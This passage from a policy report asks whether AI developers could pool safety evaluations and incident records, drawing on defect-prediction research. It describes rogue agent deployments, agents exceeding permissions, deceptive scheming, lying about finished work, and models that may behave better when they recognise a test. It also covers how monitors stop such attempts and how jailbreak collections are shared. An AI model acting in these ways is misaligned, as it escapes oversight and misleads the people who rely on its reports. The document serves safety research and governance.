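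CLIFF and MORPH barely change the defect rate, because CLIFF keeps the same percentage of defective classes as of clean ones and MORPH never changes the labels. In the version of Ant that Peters used, 166 of 1,066 classes (15.6%) were defective. If the owner shared 10% of each group, the table would contain about 17 defective classes and 90 clean ones, a defect rate of 15.9%. Anyone who knew that the owner had shared 10% could also estimate how many classes Ant has.

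Mixing several owners' records makes it harder to tell whose they are, but not impossible. Peters assumes that no owner is extreme, because if Microsoft joined a group of start-ups, everyone would recognise the records from Windows by their size. The order of contributions can also reveal an owner. The second owner to contribute receives a collection containing only the first owner's records, and knows whose they are unless someone relays the collection anonymously.

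Federated learning can also expose facts about a company as a whole. The server needs each owner's record count to weight the average. Almity's averaging also depends on the balance between defective and clean modules, so the server presumably receives some information about each owner's defect rate.

A data owner could hide its defect rate by sharing equal numbers of defective and clean records. A recipient that wants to find bugs would lose little, because it should use its own defect rate anyway, but recipients could not use the data to learn how often failures occur.

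Companies can calculate a total without revealing their individual figures. Peters describes the method using the ages of people at a conference, and it works equally well for defects. Suppose company A has 70 defective modules, B has 30 and C has 200. A picks a secret random number, say 5,000, adds its 70 and passes 5,070 to B. B adds its 30 and passes 5,100 to C, which adds its 200 and returns 5,300 to A. A subtracts 5,000 and announces a total of 300. The companies can then count all their modules the same way and divide 300 by that count to get the pooled defect rate.

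B cannot work out A's figure without the secret number, but A and C could work out B's by comparing what A sent with what C received. If the companies don't collude, each learns only the pooled rate. A recipient then cannot check whether any donor resembles it, or whether the pooled rate is a good estimate of its own rate.

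## What AI developers share now and what they withhold

Leading AI developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, and they let a few outside organisations examine their models under contract. Neither arrangement is a pool of records like the ones defect researchers tested, but the terms companies have accepted or resisted probably show what they would put into a pool better than their general statements in favour of cooperation do.

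### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The six companies involved are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to establish legal protections. The agreement covers three categories:

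| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Prompts that get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks); poisoned training data |
| Threats | People trying to gain unauthorised access to a model, and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help make weapons of mass destruction, to hack, or to act autonomously |

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These include detecting attacks, designing evaluations, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may also use it to generate synthetic training data that corrects a known weakness in its own model. It may not use a rival's warning about a new capability to build a better product. That restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have read.

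The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how. Some of the protection probably comes from the exchange's narrow scope, since a company can warn others about a jailbreak without mentioning its prices, release dates or training methods.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members exchanged information in all three categories, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

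The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies, but outsiders can't check this because, in its accounts of the agreement, the Forum leaves out how many items members exchanged, which companies supplied them, and what any company changed as a result. One member might have supplied nearly everything. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, since a published list would help attackers, but it could publish the number exchanged without that risk.

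The Forum plans a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Each new participant could supply warnings that nobody else has, but also adds another place where a dangerous technique could leak.

### Mostly warnings and countermeasures

Most of what the Forum describes is useful for passing on warnings, not for training predictors or estimating how often failures occur:

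| What members share | Main use |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and jailbreaks | Warning; a large collection could also train a detector |
| Information about attackers | Warning |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Warning, and a reason to run a test |
| Test data on biology and hacking | Testing the recipient's own model |
| Safety protocols and guidance | Countermeasure |

The jailbreak collections come closest to defect data. A company could train a filter on them to recognise similar prompts, using its own users' prompts as the harmless examples. The filter might suffer from distribution shift if attackers phrase their prompts differently for each company's model. But the company could first test which shared jailbreaks work on its own model, whereas a software firm can't use another firm's module measurements to test its own code for the same bug.

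Shared test data avoids much of the problem in the same way. The recipient runs the test questions on its own model, so it never has to assume that another company's result applies to its model.

The Forum's accounts contain no mention of the figures needed to calculate rates, such as how many sessions each company ran or how many went wrong. The poor record of cross-company defect predictors is therefore weak evidence against the Forum's exchange, which mostly doesn't depend on prediction.

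### The abandoned agreement to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more direct exchange. They had run joint tests in 2025, and in 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers. The Information first reported the news in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had access to the other's commercially released models through an API, the interface through which software developers use a model, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

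The talks reached the contract stage and then failed. According to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the deal “was abandoned for unknown reasons”. Ehsan, who writes for investors, offers some explanations that are conjecture but worth comparing with the reported terms.

One risk is that each company would have shown its closest rival where its model was weak. That would be serious if the tests covered unreleased models, but any customer can already probe the released ones, though perhaps less skilfully than a rival's staff. Another risk is distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Customers can do this too, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent it.

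Legal liability is the explanation that best fits the terms. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Elon Musk, who suggested a similar plan for cross-testing, said the liability then “would be enormous”. Limiting the tests to released models reduces this risk only a little, because a company that keeps selling a model after a warning faces the same problem. Members of a safety data pool would also face this risk, since every warning they received would be evidence of what they knew and when.

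Even a signed agreement might not have produced any data to pool. If the promise covered the models' answers, each tester would have had to discard its transcripts and keep only its conclusions.

### Antitrust risk

Felstead's concern about antitrust law became more pressing in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim that this coordination could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver.

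Warning a competitor about a jailbreak is very different from agreeing to delay products, but pooling evaluation results would be closer to such an agreement. Competitors could use a hacking score for an unreleased model to estimate how capable the next product will be, and a company that learns its rivals are far behind may decide to delay its own release. Company lawyers could reasonably approve the Forum's exchange and still object to such a pool.

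### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator can study a company's private data without passing it to competitors. Companies have accepted this more readily than sharing data directly with each other, but they disagree with evaluators about how much the public may see.

Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the nonprofit evaluator METR's June report on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also called a check for confidential material very reasonable, because developers need to be able to share technical details with an evaluator without those details spreading further.

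Material that developers show evaluators but withhold from the public can be central to the risk being evaluated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of a risk report. Anthropic also gave METR an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research.

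In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings “without editorial control”, and OpenAI endorsed “editorial independence” days later. But both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab might take its secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

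The rule against embedded evaluators working at two labs would make leaks less likely but comparison harder. Someone who has seen both companies' systems can best judge whether a failure at one is likely to happen at the other. If the rule covered whole organisations rather than individuals, no embedded evaluator could make that comparison first-hand.

Both companies disputed parts of this picture, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models initially need its approval for their reports. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over entire reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers if it cut a lot. Both companies were still seeking strict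 control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Some of the conflict would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. Another person told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In its June report, for example, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had not trained its model against the model's written reasoning, since such training can push a model to conceal its intentions. A company could plausibly call that detail of its training a trade secret.

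The timing of publication is easier to settle. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. A short delay protects users from attackers who would exploit the weakness, and does the public little harm if assessors can publish afterwards.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

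| Evaluator | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |

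Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit takes no payment. The terms give evaluators more access than earlier ones did, but still leave OpenAI considerable control. Transluce's staff can examine at least one internal-only model, including its raw reasoning, and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will cover only released ones. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

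Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Both evaluators may tell readers when the restrictions affected their conclusions. That concession is useful because readers who know evidence is missing can be less confident in those conclusions.

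In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators “employee-like access”, and critics say the programme falls short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an “awkward overpromise” that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

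The programme also falls short for pooling because it may produce detailed findings about OpenAI without comparable findings about its competitors. Anthropic named a different firm, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. If each company has its own evaluators, tests and redaction rules, readers who see different results won't know whether the models differ or only the methods do.

### One report on four developers

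METR has come closest to combining several companies' private information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then published a report on the industry as a whole, which the companies had no right to approve.

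METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small “rogue deployments”, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to shut down. No company could have drawn conclusions about the whole industry from its own data. The exercise therefore shows that a trusted intermediary can produce useful findings while competitors see little of one another's information.

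METR reports that it made concessions in return for the companies' cooperation. Any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to the conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

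The right to withdraw quietly is the most troublesome of these terms for estimating how often failures occur. Suppose five companies run the same number of agent sessions, and their agents exceed their permissions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26 times per million sessions. The average is 8. If the last company withdraws before publication, the average falls to 3.5, and readers cannot tell that anything is missing. A company with similarly weak safeguards would also lose data from the donor it most resembles.

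METR's collection of individual cases has a similar gap. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Shared anonymously by participating companies | 2 |

Only two of the 44 incidents came from the companies' private contributions. For the rest, METR included every public incident described in enough detail, so a company that publishes more appears more often. Anthropic's seven-to-one ratio of incidents to OpenAI's therefore doesn't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice. The two private cases can still serve as warnings, but because they are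 anonymous, other developers have less information for judging whether the company's systems resemble their own.

### The planned Standards Authority

Common rules for tests and reports would make such comparisons easier. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea, using as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

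*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body, tentatively given that name, that would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports. It would also cover the certification of outside auditors. It is still unclear how the body would enforce its rules. A reporting standard also doesn't by itself give members access to one another's reports.

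Standards could remove differences that come only from how companies measure. If two companies run the same hacking test with the same time limit and tools, a gap between their scores is more likely to reflect the models. If both define a near miss in the same way, their counts are easier to compare. But the companies' models, users and safeguards would still differ, so one company's failure rate could still be a poor estimate of another's.

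The critics object mainly to who would write the rules. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a “cartel” under the guise of safety and asked whose interests the rules would protect. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money because large-scale testing requires expensive computing and highly paid experts. His point about cost is fair, but this funding would leave the body dependent on the companies it tests.

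The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. They turned to a private one after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so the realistic alternative for now may be no common standard. Outside testing is also still largely voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

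Mandatory reporting would reduce that discretion, and some governments have begun to require it for serious incidents. The Forum warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The argument serves the companies' interests, but it is plausible for near misses, which a company can often keep to itself. A standards body run by the largest developers would have to show that its definitions don't leave out the events its members would rather not report. It would also have to decide whether to let smaller companies such as Cohere, which probably have fewer records, see the data.

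## Whether filtering could make shared evaluation results useful

If developers agreed on common tests, a company about to release a model could look up other companies' models with similar scores and see how those models behaved after release. That would be local filtering applied to evaluation results:

| | Defect prediction | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A module | A released model |
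| Inputs | Size, complexity, change history | Test scores and test conditions |
| Outcome | Defective or clean | How often the model misbehaves in use |
| Donor cases | Other companies' modules | Other companies' models |

For filtering to work, all the companies must take the same measurements and label outcomes in the same way. The pool must also hold enough donor models, including some similar to the recipient's. A given score must mean roughly the same thing across companies and successive model generations.

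Outsiders can collect many evaluation results themselves, which is an advantage over defect data. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests on up to 192 language models from many developers through an online service. A pool would mainly add results for unreleased models and, more importantly, records of how released models behaved in use.

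### When two developers ran each other's tests

In the summer of 2025, a year before their talks on a binding agreement failed, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models are now old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the problems of comparing such scores remain.

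| OpenAI's test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Following the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more errors |
| Scheming, such as lying about finished work | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

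Anthropic's tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned. Of OpenAI's models, o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs.

Both companies switched off some of their models' usual safeguards, which would have interfered with the tests. The scores therefore describe models with less protection than they have in use. Anthropic's aim, as quoted in ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, was to understand “the most concerning actions that these models might try to take”. The company said it was not trying to recreate real-world conditions.

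OpenAI said it was not attempting exact “apples-to-apples” comparisons, because it had different access to Anthropic's models and knew its own much better. It had also built some of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. People had found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to the others. Its researchers had developed almost all of the 13 scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. A Claude model could have done well on such tests because nobody had yet looked for its weaknesses.

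Giving every model the same conditions made one test fairer, but less like the way a business would use GPT-4.1. The test required a model to act as a mathematics tutor without revealing the answer. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message" for such instructions, and with it GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 and o3 above 0.98. Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of the main comparison.

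The grading was uneven too. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI used 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations, and an automatic grader scored the answers. When staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models. The grader often marked polite refusals and redirections as failures, and did so more often with Claude. A filter that compared raw scores would have treated the gap as real and chosen the wrong donors.

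### Placing many companies' models on one scale

The best evidence that pooling across developers can work comes from tests of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. Their formula is:

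score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4o would score σ(3 × −0.23), or 33%, and GPT-5 would score σ(3 × 0.65), or 88%.

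A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of one easy benchmark at zero. They can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. In a harder test, the researchers used capability to predict a measure from outside the collection, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Pooled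 scores from many companies predicted task length better than most individual benchmarks did.

The developer still matters after accounting for capability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Earlier researchers had allowed for such differences by giving each family of models its own parameters. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer has trained in a similar way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families. In their formula, a model's capability *S* depends on the amount of computation *F* used to train it:

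*S* = *θ*_f × log(*F*) + *ν*_f

The slope *θ*_f and starting level *ν*_f are specific to family *f*, because some developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. The relation between capability and performance on harder tasks is the same for every family. A developer can therefore estimate the shared relation from donors' models, but it needs at least two models from its own new family, and preferably more, to estimate that family's slope and starting level.

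Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced that requirement to one model. Their method assumes that all families share the same slopes and differ only in their starting levels. Using data from the smallest model in a family, they predicted the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks, often with smaller errors than the alternatives. This is a stronger form of local adaptation than Turhan's filter, which uses no local outcomes. Its main weakness is that it usually still needs data from one model in the new family.

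### Safety scores need more than one number

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a similar formula for individual questions on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation between models. Ruan and colleagues had found that one trait explained nearly 80% of the variation in capabilities, but the two studies used different methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

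Three traits, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm, together explained 77% of the variation in safety results. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal. A model that refuses too much could therefore have the same average safety score as one that refuses too little. A filter that matched models on that average would treat the two as similar, so the filter would have to compare the traits separately.

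Running the same tests everywhere need not be expensive. On several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough to recover its result, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Choosing the benchmark is harder. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes substantial disagreement among existing safety benchmarks, so a model's nearest neighbours on one might be far from it on another.

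### Whether test scores predict behaviour in use

Putting test results on a common scale helps a filter only if the results are related to what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, notes, for example, that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

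OpenAI has compared the two directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the company's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and compared the results with how often each model misbehaved in ChatGPT. The results for extremist content were:

| Model | Unsafe answers in the test | Rate in use, per 100,000 answers |
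|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 4.6 |

All four models scored perfectly on this test, but their rates in use differed widely. The lowest rate is based on very few cases, so the exact ratios between the rates are unreliable. Even so, a filter using this test would have treated the four models as identical.

Other categories had more informative scores, but these often mispredicted whether the rate in use would rise or fall. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in the test but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in use. In 13 cases, a category's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The tests predicted the direction correctly in seven of them, about what would be expected by chance.

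The researchers did much better with a method called deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the previous model, remove its last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts the bad answers. This predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

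Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting without tests, by assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and had no significant advantage overall, although it did better where rates had changed a lot. As in defect prediction, a simple rule based on a company's own data was hard to beat. A large developer that already has its last model's record and millions of conversations to replay would probably gain little from other companies' test scores.

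All these models came from one company, which used the same graders throughout. Predictions about one company's models based on another's would presumably be worse. The tests may still serve their main purpose of finding out what a model does under pressure, including in situations too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

### A public test and a common judge

A new developer has no conversations to replay, and privacy usually prevents other companies from sharing theirs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT. Any company can replay these conversations with its own model, so all companies would use the same inputs.

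Williams and colleagues report that the rates of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models on WildChat, a public dataset, were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in actual use. The average error was 2.44 times with WildChat and 1.75 times with recent private conversations. With WildChat, errors were about 37 times larger in six categories linked to agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, than in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so the method is least reliable for the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

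Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four developers. They used GPT-5.4 to flag answers as misaligned, because developers disagree about what content is acceptable and OpenAI's own list of violations would not have been a fair standard for all of them. The resulting ranking of models closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

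The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri, a competitor's tool, is more reassuring, but it may only mean that both methods mostly detect ordinary failures, such as invented facts, and reveal little about rare and serious ones.

A common judge labels every company's test answers by the same standard, but the pool also needs comparable labels for behaviour in use. If one company permits violent fiction and another forbids it, the same story would count as a failure at only one of them. To make those labels comparable, the companies would have to run the same judge on samples of their private conversations and share the totals.

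They could reveal even less by sharing only a ratio. A developer that finds 30 failures per 100,000 answers on WildChat and 60 per 100,000 in use could report only that its failure rate in use is twice its rate on WildChat. If several developers reported similar ratios, a newcomer could multiply its own WildChat rate by the typical ratio to estimate its rate in use. The published comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it's unclear whether other developers' ratios are similar. Williams and colleagues have encouraged other developers to check.

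### Few donors, and none ahead of the newest model

Defect researchers could draw on thousands of modules, but a pool of evaluation results would have one case for each released model. If the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement each contributed ten models, the pool would hold 60. A filter that picked the ten nearest neighbours would take a sixth of the pool, including some poor matches. Many of the 60 would also be successive versions of the same model, so they would provide less independent evidence than 60 unrelated models.

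OpenAI's study had even fewer cases. Williams and colleagues converted test scores into predicted rates for GPT-5.4 by fitting a line for each category to data from three earlier models. Deployment simulation gave better estimates in six of nine categories, perhaps partly because three points are too few to fit a line reliably.

The leading developers' models are at least close to one another in general capability. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other when the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the gap was four or five months of progress. But a model that sets a new record has only weaker neighbours. Averaging their results can't reveal misbehaviour that appears only at higher capability, just as a pool of short functions can't show how often very long ones fail.

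The relation between scores and behaviour may also change as models improve. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will understate how often it misbehaves in use, and a newer model might be better at recognising tests. An older and a newer model could then have the same score but behave differently in use, a concept shift that no filter on scores can detect.

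Even a single model's record is unstable. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week during one model's release than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions after release. A donor's record would therefore need a date and a description of the product at the time.

### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, two companies, a data donor and a recipient, sell AI agents to businesses. Both agents fail 40% of the tasks in a shared safety test, which the companies run with safeguards off. In use, each agent tries to exceed its permissions in a quarter of deployments. The donor's monitoring system stops nearly all of these attempts, while the recipient's stops few.

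| | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed in the test | 40% | 40% |
| Deployments with an attempt | 25% | 25% |
| Attempts stopped | 92% | 20% |
| Deployments with misbehaviour | 2% | 20% |

The recipient knows the shared test results and the donor's rate of 2%, but not yet its own rate. The donor's model is its nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so the filter predicts 2%. With 1,000 customers, the recipient would expect trouble at 20 of them, but it would actually occur at 200.

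A small trial would show that the donor's rate does not apply. Suppose the company starts with 20 customers and the agent misbehaves at four of them. If the true rate were the donor's 2%, four or more failures would occur in fewer than one such trial in a thousand. The trial alone can't establish the correct rate, since four failures in 20 are consistent with anything from about 6% to 44%.

The company could also combine the two sources:

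estimate = (*w* × donor's rate + local failures) ÷ (*w* + local deployments)

Here *w* is the number of local deployments that the company considers the donor's rate to be worth.

| Local deployments | Local failures | Estimate if *w* = 10 | Estimate if *w* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 4 | 14% | 7% |
| 100 | 20 | 18% | 14% |

A company that gives the donor's rate too much weight will take longer to correct its estimate. If *w* is 50, the donor's rate still keeps the estimate well below 20% after 100 deployments, and the company would do better to use only its own data.

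The company can also use its local results, which show that its agents misbehave about ten times as often as predicted from the donor's record, to adjust the prediction for its next model. If that model's score corresponds to a 1% rate at the donor, the company should expect about 10%, provided that neither company's safeguards have changed. This adjustment works like the starting level for each family in *Sloth*.

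Alternatively, the donor could report that it stops 92% of attempts. The recipient could then work out that the agent makes an attempt in 25% of deployments, test its own monitoring, and predict a rate of 20% before its first customer signs up. Donors may be reluctant to disclose this number, because attackers and competitors would learn how often the safeguards fail. The companies could instead test complete products with their safeguards on, which would at least let the filter distinguish the two agents.

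Twenty customers were enough in this example only because misbehaviour was common. If the rates were 2 and 20 per 100,000 conversations, closer to many of the rates OpenAI measured in ChatGPT, the company would need about 20,000 conversations to expect four failures at the higher rate. A large developer could collect that many in a limited release. But a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a trial of a million.

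## Whether filtering could make shared incident records useful

A failure too rare to appear in one company's trials may already have happened at another. Incident records could therefore be the most useful data to share, but a pool can hold only the incidents that somebody notices, records and passes on. California, New York and the European Union now require some reporting, though almost none of it reaches other developers.

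### What developers must report, and to whom

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
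- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

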